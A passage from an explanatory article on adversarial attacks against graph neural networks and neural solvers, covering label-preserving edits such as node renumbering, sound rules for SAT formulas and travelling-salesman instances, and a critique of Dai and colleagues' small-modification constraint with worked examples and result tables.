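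Song and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using two classifiers with certified defences, which give a mathematical guarantee against small changes. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the guarantees capped an attacker's success at 35.0% of images for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. Song and colleagues generated new images that the classifiers got wrong and asked people which digit they saw. People recognized the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for the first classifier and 88.8% for the second. These percentages are not directly comparable with the guarantees because they count generated images, not test images. Song and colleagues also point out that the original defence is not broken, since its guarantee does not cover completely new images.

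### What the original graph contributes

An edit limit restricts the attacker to graphs within a set number of edits of the original graph. Without one, the attack depends on the original graph only through its label.

One reason to limit the attack to a few edge changes is that it keeps the search near graphs that actually occur. Three rings of 15 nodes are a valid input to a model that counts components, but the random generator would almost never produce them. A model that fails only on such graphs may still be useful, but it has a more serious problem if changing one edge in many ordinary test graphs makes it fail. In the experiment, this happened for close to half of the test graphs.

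Comparison with the original graph also makes an error easier to explain. If the model classifies $G$ correctly but misclassifies a graph that has the same true label and differs by one edge, then that edge caused the error. Dai and colleagues could connect failures to 4-hop paths because they knew which edge the attacker had added. When a misclassified graph can come from anywhere in the class, there is no original to compare it with.

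This only works if the model classified the original correctly. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate unrestricted adversarial images, therefore keeps this condition even though it drops the usual limits on pixel changes. *SoK* (2024), which systematizes what attackers know, defines an adversarial example as any input crafted to get an incorrect answer, and a grounded adversarial example as one the attacker made from a benign sample.

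A starting point can also keep a search from always returning the same answer. Song and colleagues generate each image from a vector of random numbers and penalize the search for moving far from a randomly chosen starting vector. They note that without the penalty, the search might always find the same example for each class. Their starting vector is not a real image, so getting varied results this way doesn't require an original image from the dataset.

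Whether the original input matters for security depends on what the attacker can do. The borrower who befriends creditworthy people on Facebook has to start from their existing account and history, so misclassifications far from that starting point are of little use to them. Someone who can submit any molecule to a toxicity classifier is more like the forger of stop signs, and any misclassified molecule in the class may be good enough for them.

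### Why train a model if a perfect one exists

One objection to explicit semantics is that if $f^*$ gives the true label of every graph, we don't need the learned model $f$. This is correct for counting components, where nobody needs structure2vec because a simple traversal does the task perfectly.

The experiment is meant to show how the learned model fails, and Dai and colleagues say in their abstract that such attacks can be used to diagnose classifiers. Diagnosis requires knowing the correct answers, which the gold-standard classifier $f^*$ provides. With $f^*$ we know that every successful attack is a real error, so the accuracy of 53.70% under attack cannot be the result of edits that changed the correct answer. The model's ordinary accuracy of 97.53% did not reveal these errors.

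The gold-standard classifier $f^*$ can also help repair the model, because it correctly labels adversarial graphs with almost no effort. Dai and colleagues argue that adding these graphs to the training data for this task amounts to enlarging the training set and should therefore help. They did not test this, and tried only a less demanding defence, randomly dropping edges during training, on node classification.

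In other tasks, $f^*$ exists but is too slow or expensive to use routinely. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) defines its oracle as the process that generates a task's true labels, and notes that for images this is often a group of human annotators. People can label a few thousand images for a test, but not every image a deployed system receives, so a learned model is still useful.

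The effort of labelling also depends on how many graphs need labels. Checking every one-edge edit to a 45-node graph takes up to 990 traversals, which a computer finishes almost instantly, but human annotators would have to make up to 990 judgements for a single test example. For some problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, even one exact answer can take a long time to compute. Edits with a known effect on the answer, like those of Geisler and colleagues, avoid this computation.

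The diagnosis is less certain for other tasks. Component counting depends entirely on the structure of the graph, and every node has the same feature. The three-rings argument fails when nodes have different features, as papers in Cora do. A model that miscounts components may still classify papers well. The experiment also can't be repeated in the same form on citation graphs, because no procedure returns the true topic of every paper. In their tests on these graphs, Dai and colleagues therefore limit the number and location of edits instead.

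## Edits whose effect on the true label can be proved

Even when a gold-standard classifier $f^*$ exists, running it on every edited graph usually takes too many resources. One alternative is to run it once, on the original graph, and allow only edits whose effect on the true label can be proved.

Geisler and colleagues call a set of edits sound if the correct answer for every edited example can be proved, and efficient if that answer can be found without running a solver on the example. With a sound set, researchers never score a correct prediction as an error, but the set can leave out many harmless edits.

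### Renumbering the nodes

Renumbering the nodes is the simplest edit that provably preserves the true label. Graphs that differ only in the names of their nodes are isomorphic, and they have the same true label in any task where the names mean nothing. Isomorphic graphs can still have very different edges. For example, the path 1–2–3–4 has the edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, while the path 2–4–1–3 has the edges 2–4, 1–4 and 1–3. Four nodes form six pairs, and each pair is an edge in exactly one of these graphs, so the two differ as much as two graphs on four nodes can. Renaming node 2 as 1, 4 as 2, 1 as 3 and 3 as 4 turns the second path into the first.

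The alignment that Schuchardt and colleagues carry out before counting edits gives a distance between graphs:

$$\hat d(A,A')=\min_{P}\ d\big(A,\,PA'P^{\top}\big)$$

Here $A$ and $A'$ are the adjacency matrices, $d$ counts the node pairs on which two graphs differ, and $P$ runs over all matrices that renumber the nodes. The result is the graph edit distance, the smallest number of edges we must add or delete to turn one graph into a renumbered copy of the other. The distance between the two paths is 0.

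Other distances also don't depend on how the nodes are numbered, so Schuchardt and colleagues justify this one with three requirements. The distance must not change when we renumber the second graph. It must never exceed the plain count $d$, so that graphs that were close stay close. It must also be the largest distance that meets the first two requirements, which rules out a useless distance that is always 0.

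Only $\hat d$ meets all three, and the proof is short. Suppose some distance $\gamma$ ignores numbering and never exceeds $d$. Then for every renumbering $P$,

$$\gamma(A,A')=\gamma(A,PA'P^{\top})\le d(A,PA'P^{\top}),$$

so $\gamma$ cannot be larger than the minimum over all $P$, which is $\hat d$.

A limit of one edit allows many more graphs under this measure. For the path 1–2–3–4, a plain limit of one changed edge allows seven graphs, including the path itself. An edit distance of at most one allows 42 of the 64 possible graphs on four nodes. Both sets contain the same five shapes, but the larger set includes every numbering of each shape.

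### Robustness when the right answer has to move

Renumbering a graph's nodes can also change the correct output of a node classifier. Suppose the task is to label each node of a path as an end (E) or a middle (M). For the path 1–2–3–4, the correct labels in order of node number are E, M, M, E. For 2–4–1–3, they are M, E, E, M. These lists differ at every position, so a perfect classifier would fail under a definition that required the list to stay the same.

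Schuchardt and colleagues undo the renumbering before they compare. They call a prediction robust if

$$\max_{A',\,P}\ d_{\text{out}}\Big(f(A),\ P^{\top}f\big(PA'P^{\top}\big)\Big)\le\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(A,A')\le\epsilon$$

The attacker may change at most $\epsilon$ edges, $d_{\text{out}}$ counts the nodes whose predicted labels differ, and we tolerate at most $\delta$ such differences. Multiplying by $P^{\top}$ puts the labels back in their original order. If $\epsilon$ is 0, the formula tests only whether the classifier handles renumbering of the nodes correctly. If we fix $P$ to the identity, we get the ordinary definition of robustness.

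Matching the two output lists as well as possible, just as $\hat d$ matches the two graphs, would be simpler but would let bad classifiers through. A model that outputs E, M, M, E for both paths misclassifies every node of the second, but its two lists still match because each has two Es and two Ms.

Taken literally, the definition asks us to check every renumbering, and even deciding whether the edit distance between two graphs is below a given limit is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large graphs. A model that respects renumbering makes the check unnecessary. For such a model $f(PA'P^{\top})=P\,f(A')$, so

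$$P^{\top}f\big(PA'P^{\top}\big)=P^{\top}P\,f(A')=f(A')$$

and $P$ drops out. A guarantee against $\epsilon$ edge changes, such as the exact one that *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) computes, is then already a guarantee for every graph within edit distance $\epsilon$. Message-passing networks respect renumbering, so this applies to them.

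However, the proof that the true label stays the same covers only the renumbering. We still have to assume that the $\epsilon$ edge changes preserve the label, even though deleting a single edge, such as R–S in the five-paper graph, can change it.

### Models that read a graph as text

Language models receive a graph as a written list of edges, and renumbering the nodes changes that list. Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Serialization* that nothing in such a model forces it to give the same answer for both lists. They tested G1, a language model fine-tuned on graph problems, on ten random renumberings of its benchmark. One task in the benchmark uses graphs whose nodes fall into two groups, with edges only between the groups. In the original data, the correct solution always splits the nodes into two consecutive runs of numbers, such as 1 to 8 and 9 to 15. A model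 can learn this pattern during fine-tuning, and its performance drops when renumbering breaks the pattern.

*Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) reports that renumbering the nodes and shuffling the edge list lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter version of G1 by 15 percentage points, while a model with graph modules that don't depend on node numbering largely kept its performance. For a model like G1, renumbering is an attack that provably leaves the true label unchanged, however many entries of the adjacency matrix it changes.

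Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026), in *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, prompted three models to judge whether a graph and its renumbered copy are isomorphic. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, was correct 39.2% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never answered "yes". This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models are old by now, the prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and the experiment did not include pairs of identical, unrenumbered graphs. The models may have been biased towards answering "no".

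*GRAIN* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moves most of the problem from the model to an ordinary algorithm. The model writes out the graph it has read and passes it to the algorithm, which gives the same answer whatever the nodes are called. The training reward compares the edges in the model's graph with the true edges after matching up the node names.

### Three rules for logical formulas

Renumbering never changes the structure of a graph, so it can only expose models that depend on names. To test a message-passing network, we need sound edits that add or delete edges. Geisler and colleagues found some for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), a standard problem in computer science. For example, take the formula

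$$(v_1\lor v_2\lor\neg v_3)\land(v_1\lor v_3)$$

Each variable is true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as $v_1$ or $\neg v_3$. Each bracket is a clause, which is true if at least one of its literals is true. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes every clause true. Here, making $v_1$ true is enough.

NeuroSAT, the network they attack, reads the formula as a graph. There is one node for each literal and one for each clause, and an edge joins a literal to every clause that contains it. Adding or deleting a literal is therefore an edge edit. The true label is "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", and three rules guarantee that it stays the same:

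| Rule | Original formula | Allowed edits | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | satisfiable, with a known solution | add or delete literals | every clause keeps a literal from the solution |
| DEL | unsatisfiable | delete literals | every clause keeps at least one literal |
| ADC | unsatisfiable | add, delete or change clauses | some set of clauses that is unsatisfiable by itself remains |

Under the SAT rule, the old solution still makes every clause true. Under DEL, each deletion removes one way of making a clause true, so a formula without a solution cannot gain one. The condition is needed because Geisler and colleagues treat an empty clause as absent, and removing a whole clause could make the formula satisfiable. Under ADC, the remaining clauses still contradict each other, whatever clauses are added.

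Suppose the known solution to the example is $v_1$, $\neg v_2$, $v_3$, meaning that $v_1$ and $v_3$ are true and $v_2$ is false. The first clause contains only one literal from this solution, $v_1$, so the SAT rule forbids deleting it. But the formula would stay satisfiable without it:

$$(v_2\lor\neg v_3)\land(v_1\lor v_3)$$

is true if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both true. The old solution no longer works, but another one does. Of the five possible deletions of one literal, the rule allows four, although all five keep the true label. It is sound but incomplete.

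The rule forbids different edits depending on which solution we know. If we start from the solution with all three variables true, the first clause contains two of its literals, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and we may delete either one. To find all the harmless edits, we would need every solution or a solver that checks each edited formula, and the rule is meant to avoid that work.

A limit on the number of edits can admit a formula whose true label has changed. For example, deleting $v_1$ and $v_2$ from the first clause and $v_1$ from the second leaves $(\neg v_3)\land(v_3)$, which is unsatisfiable. A limit of three edits admits this formula with the label "satisfiable", while the SAT rule excludes it.

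### Adding a city to a round trip

In the travelling-salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Adding a city changes the correct answer, but sometimes we can work out the new one by hand. Suppose we know the shortest trip, and cities P and Q are neighbours on it. Visiting a new city Z between them costs a detour of

$$\omega(P,Z)+\omega(Z,Q)-\omega(P,Q)$$

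where $\omega$ is the distance between two cities. Geisler and colleagues prove that if this detour is smaller than the same quantity for every other pair of cities, the new shortest trip is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q.

Suppose a new trip visits Z between two other cities, R and S. Removing Z leaves a trip through the old cities, which is at least as long as the old optimum. The new trip is therefore at least as long as the old optimum plus the detour to Z between R and S. Inserting Z between P and Q in the old optimum adds a smaller detour, so it gives a shorter trip.

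Four cities at the corners of a square with 1 km sides have a shortest trip of 4 km. Suppose we add a city 100 metres inside the middle of one side. The detour from that side is about 20 metres, and the next smallest, from a diagonal, is about 125 metres, so we know without a solver that the new shortest trip is 4.02 km. If the new city is at the centre of the square instead, all four sides give the same detour. The rule then excludes the edit even though the shortest trip is clearly 4.41 km, so this rule is incomplete too.

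Because correct answers can change, Geisler and colleagues include a function $h$ that updates them. If $x$ is the original problem and $Y$ its solution, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\tilde x}\ \ell\big(f(\tilde x),\tilde Y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde x\in\mathcal B(x,Y),\qquad \tilde Y=h(\tilde x,x,Y)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\mathcal B(x,Y)$ is the perturbation set, which now depends on the known solution as well as on the problem. For a round trip, $h$ inserts the new city in the right place. In the attacks on formulas, the network gives only a yes-or-no answer and the rules keep that answer fixed, so $h$ has nothing to update. This is the error-region criterion with a computable true label. Dai and colleagues' equivalence indicator would reject every edit that changes the answer, but here such edits are welcome as long as $h$ can follow them.

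The attack on round trips adds at most five cities, moves them by gradient steps, and leaves out any that end up breaking the condition. It fooled DTSP, a network that answers whether a trip of at most a given length exists, in most cases where the correct answer was yes. On attacked problems, ConvTSP, which proposes an actual trip, returned trips more than 2% longer than the optimum. For comparison, a crude method that keeps inserting the farthest remaining city averages 2.3% above the optimum on the untouched problems. One weak point is that the proof requires the starting trip to be the shortest possible, while Geisler and colleagues describe theirs as near-optimal.

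### How NeuroSAT fails

The formulas for the main experiment have 10 to 40 variables. A generator adds random clauses until a formula becomes unsatisfiable, then removes the last clause to make a satisfiable twin. An exact solver checks satisfiability during this process, so the labels of the originals are certain.

The attacker knows the network's weights. An edge is either present or absent, so the attack temporarily allows edges of any strength between 0 and 1, follows the gradient of the loss, and then draws whole edits with probabilities equal to those strengths. The attack may change up to 5% of the literals under SAT and DEL, or add 25% more clauses under ADC.

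On satisfiable formulas, a single gradient step lowers accuracy from 79% to 26%, while one random set of edits of the same size lowers it only to 74%. When Geisler and colleagues vary the limit, changing 0.2% of the literals (two in a formula with 1,000) is enough to bring recall, the share of satisfiable formulas that the network classifies correctly, below 50%. A changed label can't explain any of these failures, because every edited formula still has its old solution. The rule also excludes some edits that preserve the label, so a stronger attacker allowed to make all such edits could only push these figures lower.

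The random baseline is a single draw, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment, but here we also know how many draws random search needs to match the attack's loss. On satisfiable formulas, it needed an average of 1,257 draws with a 1% limit and 9,532 with a 5% limit. These averages are somewhat too low because the search stopped after 20,000 draws.

The network does much better on unsatisfiable formulas, where DEL fools it in about 30% of cases. NeuroSAT's developers suspect that the network answers "unsatisfiable" until it finds a solution, which would explain the difference, since an unsatisfiable formula has no solution to find.

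The edited formulas are not especially hard for conventional software. Glucose, an ordinary SAT solver, takes about as long on the edited satisfiable formulas as on the originals, except that it solves those edited under DEL more than five times faster. DEL nevertheless makes the network wrong more often.

Geisler and colleagues also tried adversarial fine-tuning, training the network for ten more epochs (passes through the data) with 5% of the formulas attacked. For comparison, they trained another copy on 10% additional ordinary formulas.

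| Variables | Test | Regular training | More data | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 | no attack | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| 10–40 | attack | 50.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
| 50–100 | no attack | 81.1% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| 50–100 | attack | 39.4% | 37.9% | 44.4% |

The improvement under attack is small, and the fine-tuned network still gets nearly half of the attacked formulas wrong. During fine-tuning, edits to satisfiable formulas had to be kept to 1% because larger edits harmed the network's performance.

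### What a budget measures when the labels are certain

An attacker who edits images needs a limit because a large enough change alters what the picture shows, or turns it into a plain grey square. A sound set of edits avoids this problem. Under the SAT rule, an attacker could rewrite nearly every literal of a formula and get a valid formula with a known solution. Geisler and colleagues still set a perturbation budget, but they interpret it as the severity of a possible distribution shift, meaning how far the test problems may differ from those the network trained on.

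A failure within a small budget is then close to familiar problems, while a failure that requires a large budget may only show that the network does badly on unfamiliar problems. Both are errors, but how much the second kind matters depends on whether such problems occur in practice. They seem to for delivery routes, as *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2025) finds realistic layouts of cities on which existing neural solvers consistently have poor worst-case performance.

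Training data for these problems is also biased. Computing correct labels is slow, so researchers often generate problems in a way that makes the answer known in advance. Geisler and colleagues cite a proof that any efficient generator of this kind covers only an easier version of an NP-hard problem. A network can therefore score well on test data from the same generator without having learned the full task. Sound edits produce problems that the generator would not have, and labeling them takes almost no computation.

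Distance from the training data cannot fully explain NeuroSAT's failures, though. Random edits move formulas just as far as the attack does, measured by the number of literals changed, but they lower accuracy by only five percentage points.

### Why accuracy and robustness no longer conflict

Many studies of image classifiers report that training for robustness lowers accuracy on unedited images. Wrong labels may be part of the reason. Suggala and colleagues showed that accuracy can fall when a classifier is trained to keep the old label after an edit that has changed the true one.

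With sound labels this cannot happen. Let $R$ be a model's average loss on unedited problems and $R_{\text{adv}}$ its average loss under the worst allowed edit:

$$R(f)=\mathbb E\big[\ell(f(x),Y)\big],\qquad R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\tilde x\in\mathcal B(x,Y)}\ell\big(f(\tilde x),h(\tilde x,x,Y)\big)\Big]$$

The unedited problem belongs to the perturbation set, so $R$ is never larger than $R_{\text{adv}}$. A perfect solver makes both zero, so the most robust model has zero $R_{\text{adv}}$ and therefore zero $R$, which puts it among the most accurate models too. The argument works only if every problem has one definite answer, which is true of satisfiability but not necessarily of the topic of a paper.

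It also requires the perfect solver to be among the models we can train. Geisler and colleagues state that the model must be expressive enough and that we must have sufficient computing power. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (Peltonen and Wattenhofer, 2026) shows that message-passing networks can fail the expressiveness condition on formulas with just three variables. One formula requires $v_1=v_3$, $v_1\neq v_2$ and $v_2\neq v_3$, which is satisfiable. The other replaces the last requirement with $v_2=v_3$, which contradicts the first two. Written as clauses, both formulas have two literals in every clause and every literal in exactly two clauses. A message-passing network computes the same output for both, so it must get one wrong, just as structure2vec could not tell one ring of 45 nodes from three rings of 15.

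More powerful graph networks have the same problem on larger examples. In the experiments of Peltonen and Wattenhofer, simple message passing could usually tell the parts of random formulas apart, but it often could not do so for formulas from an international solver competition, many of which came from industry. This limit is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures on random formulas like those in the NeuroSAT experiment. Where it applies, even the best model we can train makes some errors, and the proof no longer rules out a trade-off between accuracy on ordinary problems and accuracy under attack.

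### When only the direction of the change is known

For many optimisation problems, finding the best answer takes too long, even for the unedited problem. *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need to find it by using edits that can never make the best answer worse. For example, halving the length of one road cannot lengthen the shortest round trip, and removing the requirement that one job wait for another cannot delay the earliest possible finish. If a solver returns a worse answer after such an edit, its answer is provably further from the optimum than before, even though the optimum is unknown.

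On scheduling problems with 50 jobs, removing such requirements made the Tetris method's schedules about 14% longer. On round trips through 20 cities, the results of LKH3, a strong conventional method, got only about 0.1% worse. This criterion also excludes some failures. If an edit shortens the best possible trip by 10 km but the solver's trip by only 2 km, the gap between them grows by 8 km, yet the attack does not count as a success.

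In *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) do not give such a proof. They attack neural solvers for problems with several competing goals, and use a conventional method's result on the same edited problem as a reference. On one knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit), their attack left a solver 7.09% behind the reference. But on a vehicle-routing problem, one of their retrained networks did 2.23% better than the reference, so the reference is not always the best possible answer. The gap therefore measures how the two methods compare, but not how far either is from the best possible answer.

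An attack on an exact solver needs no label in advance, because the solver proves its own answer. *Hard Instances on Demand* (Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei, 2026) searches for problems that make such solvers slow. The attacker may choose any problem of a fixed size, rather than editing an existing one. Measured by the fastest of three solvers on each formula, the hardest formula it found, with 200 variables, took 26 times as long to solve as the hardest from an equally large random search. It was also harder than 78% of the 498 formulas of similar size from past solver competitions.

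## Small modifications within a neighbourhood

For tasks without a gold-standard classifier, such as sorting Cora's papers by topic, Dai and colleagues put two limits on the edits themselves, a rule they call small modifications:

$$\mathcal I(G,\tilde G,c)=\mathbf 1\Big[\big|(E\setminus\tilde E)\cup(\tilde E\setminus E)\big|<m\Big]\cdot\mathbf 1\Big[\tilde E\subseteq\mathcal N(G,b)\Big]$$

Here $E$ and $\tilde E$ are the edge sets of the original and the edited graph. The first factor counts the edges that occur in only one of them, which are the added and deleted edges. The second factor uses the b-hop neighbourhood graph $\mathcal N(G,b)$, the set of all pairs of nodes at most $b$ steps apart in the original graph. The indicator returns 1 if fewer than $m$ edges differ and every edge of the edited graph belongs to $\mathcal N(G,b)$.

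*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) still measures structural changes with the count in the first factor, and counts moving an edge as two changes, a deletion and an addition.

### The friendship example

Dai and colleagues explain the two limits with a friendship network. It would look suspicious if someone added or dropped many friends in a short period, or befriended a person with whom they had no friend in common. The first limit is meant to rule out many changes at once, and the second to rule out new friendships between people with no common friend. For the second to do this, $b$ has to be 2, because two people at distance two have a common friend and two people at distance three don't.

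Real friendship data fit the example fairly well. *Supervised Random Walks* (2010), which predicts new links in social networks, used the complete Facebook network of Iceland, with 174,000 people. There, 92% of pairs who became friends already had a friend in common. In online social networks generally, more than half of new pairs do. So a limit of two hops would reject 8% of ordinary new friendships in Iceland, and possibly many more elsewhere.

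The first factor fits less well, because the formula doesn't account for how quickly edits are made. The average Icelandic user had 168 friends and added 26 more in under three months. Adding 26 friends in an afternoon would be a burst, while adding them over a winter might not be, but the formula only compares two snapshots and treats both cases the same. It also adds up edits over the whole graph, so one person with ten new friends counts the same as ten people with one new friend each (budgets for single nodes deal with this).

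A bigger problem is that the example is about which edits look suspicious, while the indicator is supposed to determine whether the true label is unchanged. These criteria agree for the fraudster who befriends creditworthy people one at a time, always through a common friend, because the fraudster looks normal and is still a fraudster, but they need not agree in general.

### The rule on a graph of six papers

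Suppose a sixth paper, U, joins the five-paper graph through an edge to T. The edges are now P–Q, P–R, Q–R, R–S, S–T and T–U. Six nodes form 15 pairs, and with $b=2$ the rule treats them as follows:

| Hops apart | Pairs | Allowed edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P–Q, P–R, Q–R, R–S, S–T, T–U | delete |
| 2 | P–S, Q–S, R–T, S–U | add |
| 3 | P–T, Q–T, R–U | none |
| 4 | P–U, Q–U | none |

Every existing edge joins nodes one hop apart, so it is in $\mathcal N(G,b)$ whenever $b \ge 1$. The second factor therefore restricts only additions, and an attacker may delete any edge in the graph as long as the total number of edge changes stays below $m$.

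The strict inequality causes a small problem. With $m=1$, fewer than one edge may differ, so the only graph that passes is the original. But Dai and colleagues describe $m$ as the maximum number of edges the attacker may modify, and their learned attack, RL-S2V, stops after exactly $m$ changes. They almost certainly meant "at most $m$". Taken literally, the formula needs $m=2$ to allow a single edit:

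| Edits allowed | $m$ in the strict formula | Graphs allowed with $b=2$ | Graphs allowed with no hop limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 56 | 121 |
| any number | 16 or more | 1,024 | 32,768 |

We can check the rule against a known true label by again using the number of connected components as the label. The six-paper graph has one component. Three of the ten single edits that the rule allows with $b=2$ change the label, because deleting R–S, S–T or T–U cuts the graph in two. The five edits that it forbids all add an edge, which leaves a connected graph connected, so none of them changes the label. The rule is therefore wrong for 8 of the 15 possible edits, with three false admissions and five false exclusions.

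On this task the hop limit does prevent the mistake of joining two components. Nodes in different components have no path between them, so they have no finite distance and no value of $b$ allows an edge between them. For the pair of trees with 20 and 25 nodes, the limit excludes all 500 edges that would merge them but still allows all 43 deletions that would split one of them.

The hop limit would also have excluded some of the most useful results of the component-counting experiment. Adding edges between nodes four hops apart exposed real errors in the model, but with $b=2$ or $b=3$ the indicator would have rejected those edges.

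### The missing target node

The target node $c$ is an argument of the indicator, but it doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the formula. If the target is P, deleting T–U is as acceptable as deleting P–Q, although T is three hops from P and the deletion cannot change a two-layer network's output for P. The formula limits the distance between the two ends of a new edge, not the distance between the edit and the target.

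The experiment on citation graphs uses the second meaning. The attacker may delete one edge within two hops of $c$, so if the target is P, the options are P–Q, P–R, Q–R and R–S. It is not entirely clear where this region ends. DeepRobust, a software library of attacks and defences, contains an adapted version of the original code. According to a comment there, the code seems to pick one end of the edge from the target's two-hop neighbours. The code then picks the other end from the surroundings of the first, so the attacker may also be able to delete an edge like S–T, which has one end three hops from P.

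In later papers, the constraint depends on the target. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*, study people who want to hide from software that finds tightly connected groups, such as money-laundering rings. Each target $t$ may change edges only inside its own $k$-hop neighbourhood $\mathcal N_k(t)$. *Blackknife* (2026), an attack on graphs with several types of node, specifies for each target which edges the attacker may delete and which edges the attacker may add.

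### Edits that cannot be undone

Unlike explicit semantics, this rule is asymmetric, because its second factor measures distances only in the original graph. The first factor is symmetric, since it counts differences, which are the same in both directions.

With $b=2$ and one edit allowed, an attacker may delete the edge 2–3 from the path 1–2–3, which isolates node 3. An attacker starting from the resulting graph may not reverse this edit by adding 2–3, because that graph has no path between nodes 2 and 3.

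An attacker can restore a deleted edge only if its ends are still at most $b$ hops apart, meaning that the edge was part of a cycle of at most $b+1$ edges. With $b=2$, that cycle is a triangle. In the six-paper graph, the attacker can therefore restore P–Q, P–R or Q–R after deleting it, but none of the other three edges. An attacker can always undo an addition by deleting the new edge.

This matters if we use the indicator to compare two graphs without knowing which came first, such as two snapshots of a network from different sources, because its value can depend on which graph we call the original.

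### Chains of allowed edits

The rule isn't transitive either. As with any limit on the number of edits, a chain of small modifications can add up to one of any size. The hop limit also lets a chain of allowed modifications produce a single edit that the rule forbids. For example, P and U are four hops apart, so the attacker may not add the edge P–U directly. But the attacker can first add P–S, which puts T two hops from P. The attacker can then add P–T, which puts U two hops from P, and then add P–U. Finally, the attacker deletes P–S and P–T. Each of the five steps is allowed, and P–U is the only change from the original graph.

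With $b=2$, such chains can turn any connected graph into any other graph on the same nodes. A connected graph with at least one missing edge always has two nodes exactly two hops apart, so the attacker can keep adding edges until every pair of nodes shares one, then delete the unwanted edges. Reversing the change may be impossible, because a chain can increase the number of components but never reduce it.

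The formula avoids all this by measuring distances in $G$, but not every attack does the same. *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lets the attacker replace an edge with a new one from the same node to a two-hop neighbour, with the two-hop neighbours recomputed after every step. P can then swap R for S, Q for T and S for U, and end up connected only to T and U, neither of which was within two hops at the start. A limit of "two hops" can therefore mean different things, depending on which graph the distances are measured in.

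### How much the hop limit excludes

Wan and colleagues tested the hop limit separately from the edit limit. They attacked a graph convolutional network that classifies graphs of proteins, once with free choice of edges and once with new edges allowed only between nodes at most two hops apart. Their attack lowered accuracy from 71.73% to 10.82% without the hop limit and did no worse with it.

Their explanation is that the edges a successful attack changes tend to cluster in a small part of the graph anyway, so the hop limit mostly forbids edits the attacker would not have made. The edit limit was also loose, at up to 3% of the square of the number of nodes (48 edits for a graph of 40 nodes), and a hop limit evidently does not compensate for that.

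In large networks with hubs, limiting edits to a node's neighbourhood may forbid many edits and still constrain an attacker very little. *Supervised Random Walks* reports that some Facebook users have several million people within two hops and as many as a hundred million within three. An attacker who can choose among millions of new connections can probably find a useful one.

Researchers also give different reasons for a hop limit. Niu and colleagues argue that attackers can usually change only edges in their own surroundings. Ma and colleagues argue that an edge between nearby nodes tends to disturb the graph's overall connectivity less than a long-range one. Dai and colleagues cite the need to avoid suspicious behaviour. These are decent reasons to expect real attacks to be local or hard to spot, but none of them shows that a local edit leaves the true label unchanged.

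### One deleted edge on four graphs

For node classification, Dai and colleagues attacked a graph convolutional network on four graphs. Citeseer, Cora and Pubmed are citation graphs, and Finance records one day's transactions on an e-commerce site. Finance has about 2.4 million nodes, which represent buyers, sellers and credit cards, and the task is to separate normal transactions from abnormal ones. The attacker could delete one edge within two hops of the target but could not add any.

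So the experiment never used the second factor of the formula, which only restricts additions. The two-hop region around $c$ is a separate rule.

The researchers also ran an exhaustive attack that tries every allowed deletion, so no attacker with the same limits can do better. The table gives accuracy on the first test set, which has 1,000 target nodes for each citation graph and 812 for Finance. The mean degrees follow from the sizes of the graphs.

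| | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean degree | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| No attack | 71.60% | 81.00% | 79.90% | 88.67% |
| Random deletion | 67.60% | 78.50% | 79.00% | 87.44% |
| GradArgmax | 63.00% | 71.30% | 72.40% | 86.33% |
| Genetic algorithm | 63.70% | 71.20% | 72.30% | 85.96% |
| RL-S2V | 62.70% | 71.20% | 72.80% | 85.43% |
| Exhaustive search | 62.50% | 70.70% | 71.80% | 85.22% |
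| Share of correct predictions lost to exhaustive search | 12.7% | 12.7% | 10.1% | 3.9% |

On Cora, about one in eight correctly classified papers has a nearby citation whose removal makes the model misclassify the paper. Because the search was exhaustive, this rate depends on the model and the allowed deletions, not on the attacker's skill. It is an upper limit on the rate of real failures, since some of the deletions may have changed the true label.

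All three more elaborate attacks come close to the result of exhaustive search. GradArgmax did poorly on whole graphs but does well here, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the lack of a pooling step.

RL-S2V also attacked a second set of targets without querying the model about them. Accuracy on Cora fell from 80.2% to 75.0%, compared with 78.4% for random deletions and 70.8% for exhaustive search. Across the four graphs, RL-S2V achieved between 55% and 93% of the largest possible drop. The edges that matter seem to have something in common that an attacker can learn from other nodes.

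To defend the model with little computation, the researchers retrained it while dropping edges at random. Under the RL-S2V attack, this raised accuracy from 71.2% to 72.8% on Cora but only from 72.8% to 72.9% on Pubmed. Some of the gain on Cora came from better overall accuracy rather than better resistance, because accuracy without an attack also rose, from 81.0% to 81.7%.

### Why they stopped at one edge

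Dai and colleagues mention that accuracy falls to 60% or lower with two edits, but they do not rely on this result. They write that nodes in these graphs have few edges on average, so deleting two or more would no longer be a small modification, and that one must take care not to change the true label.

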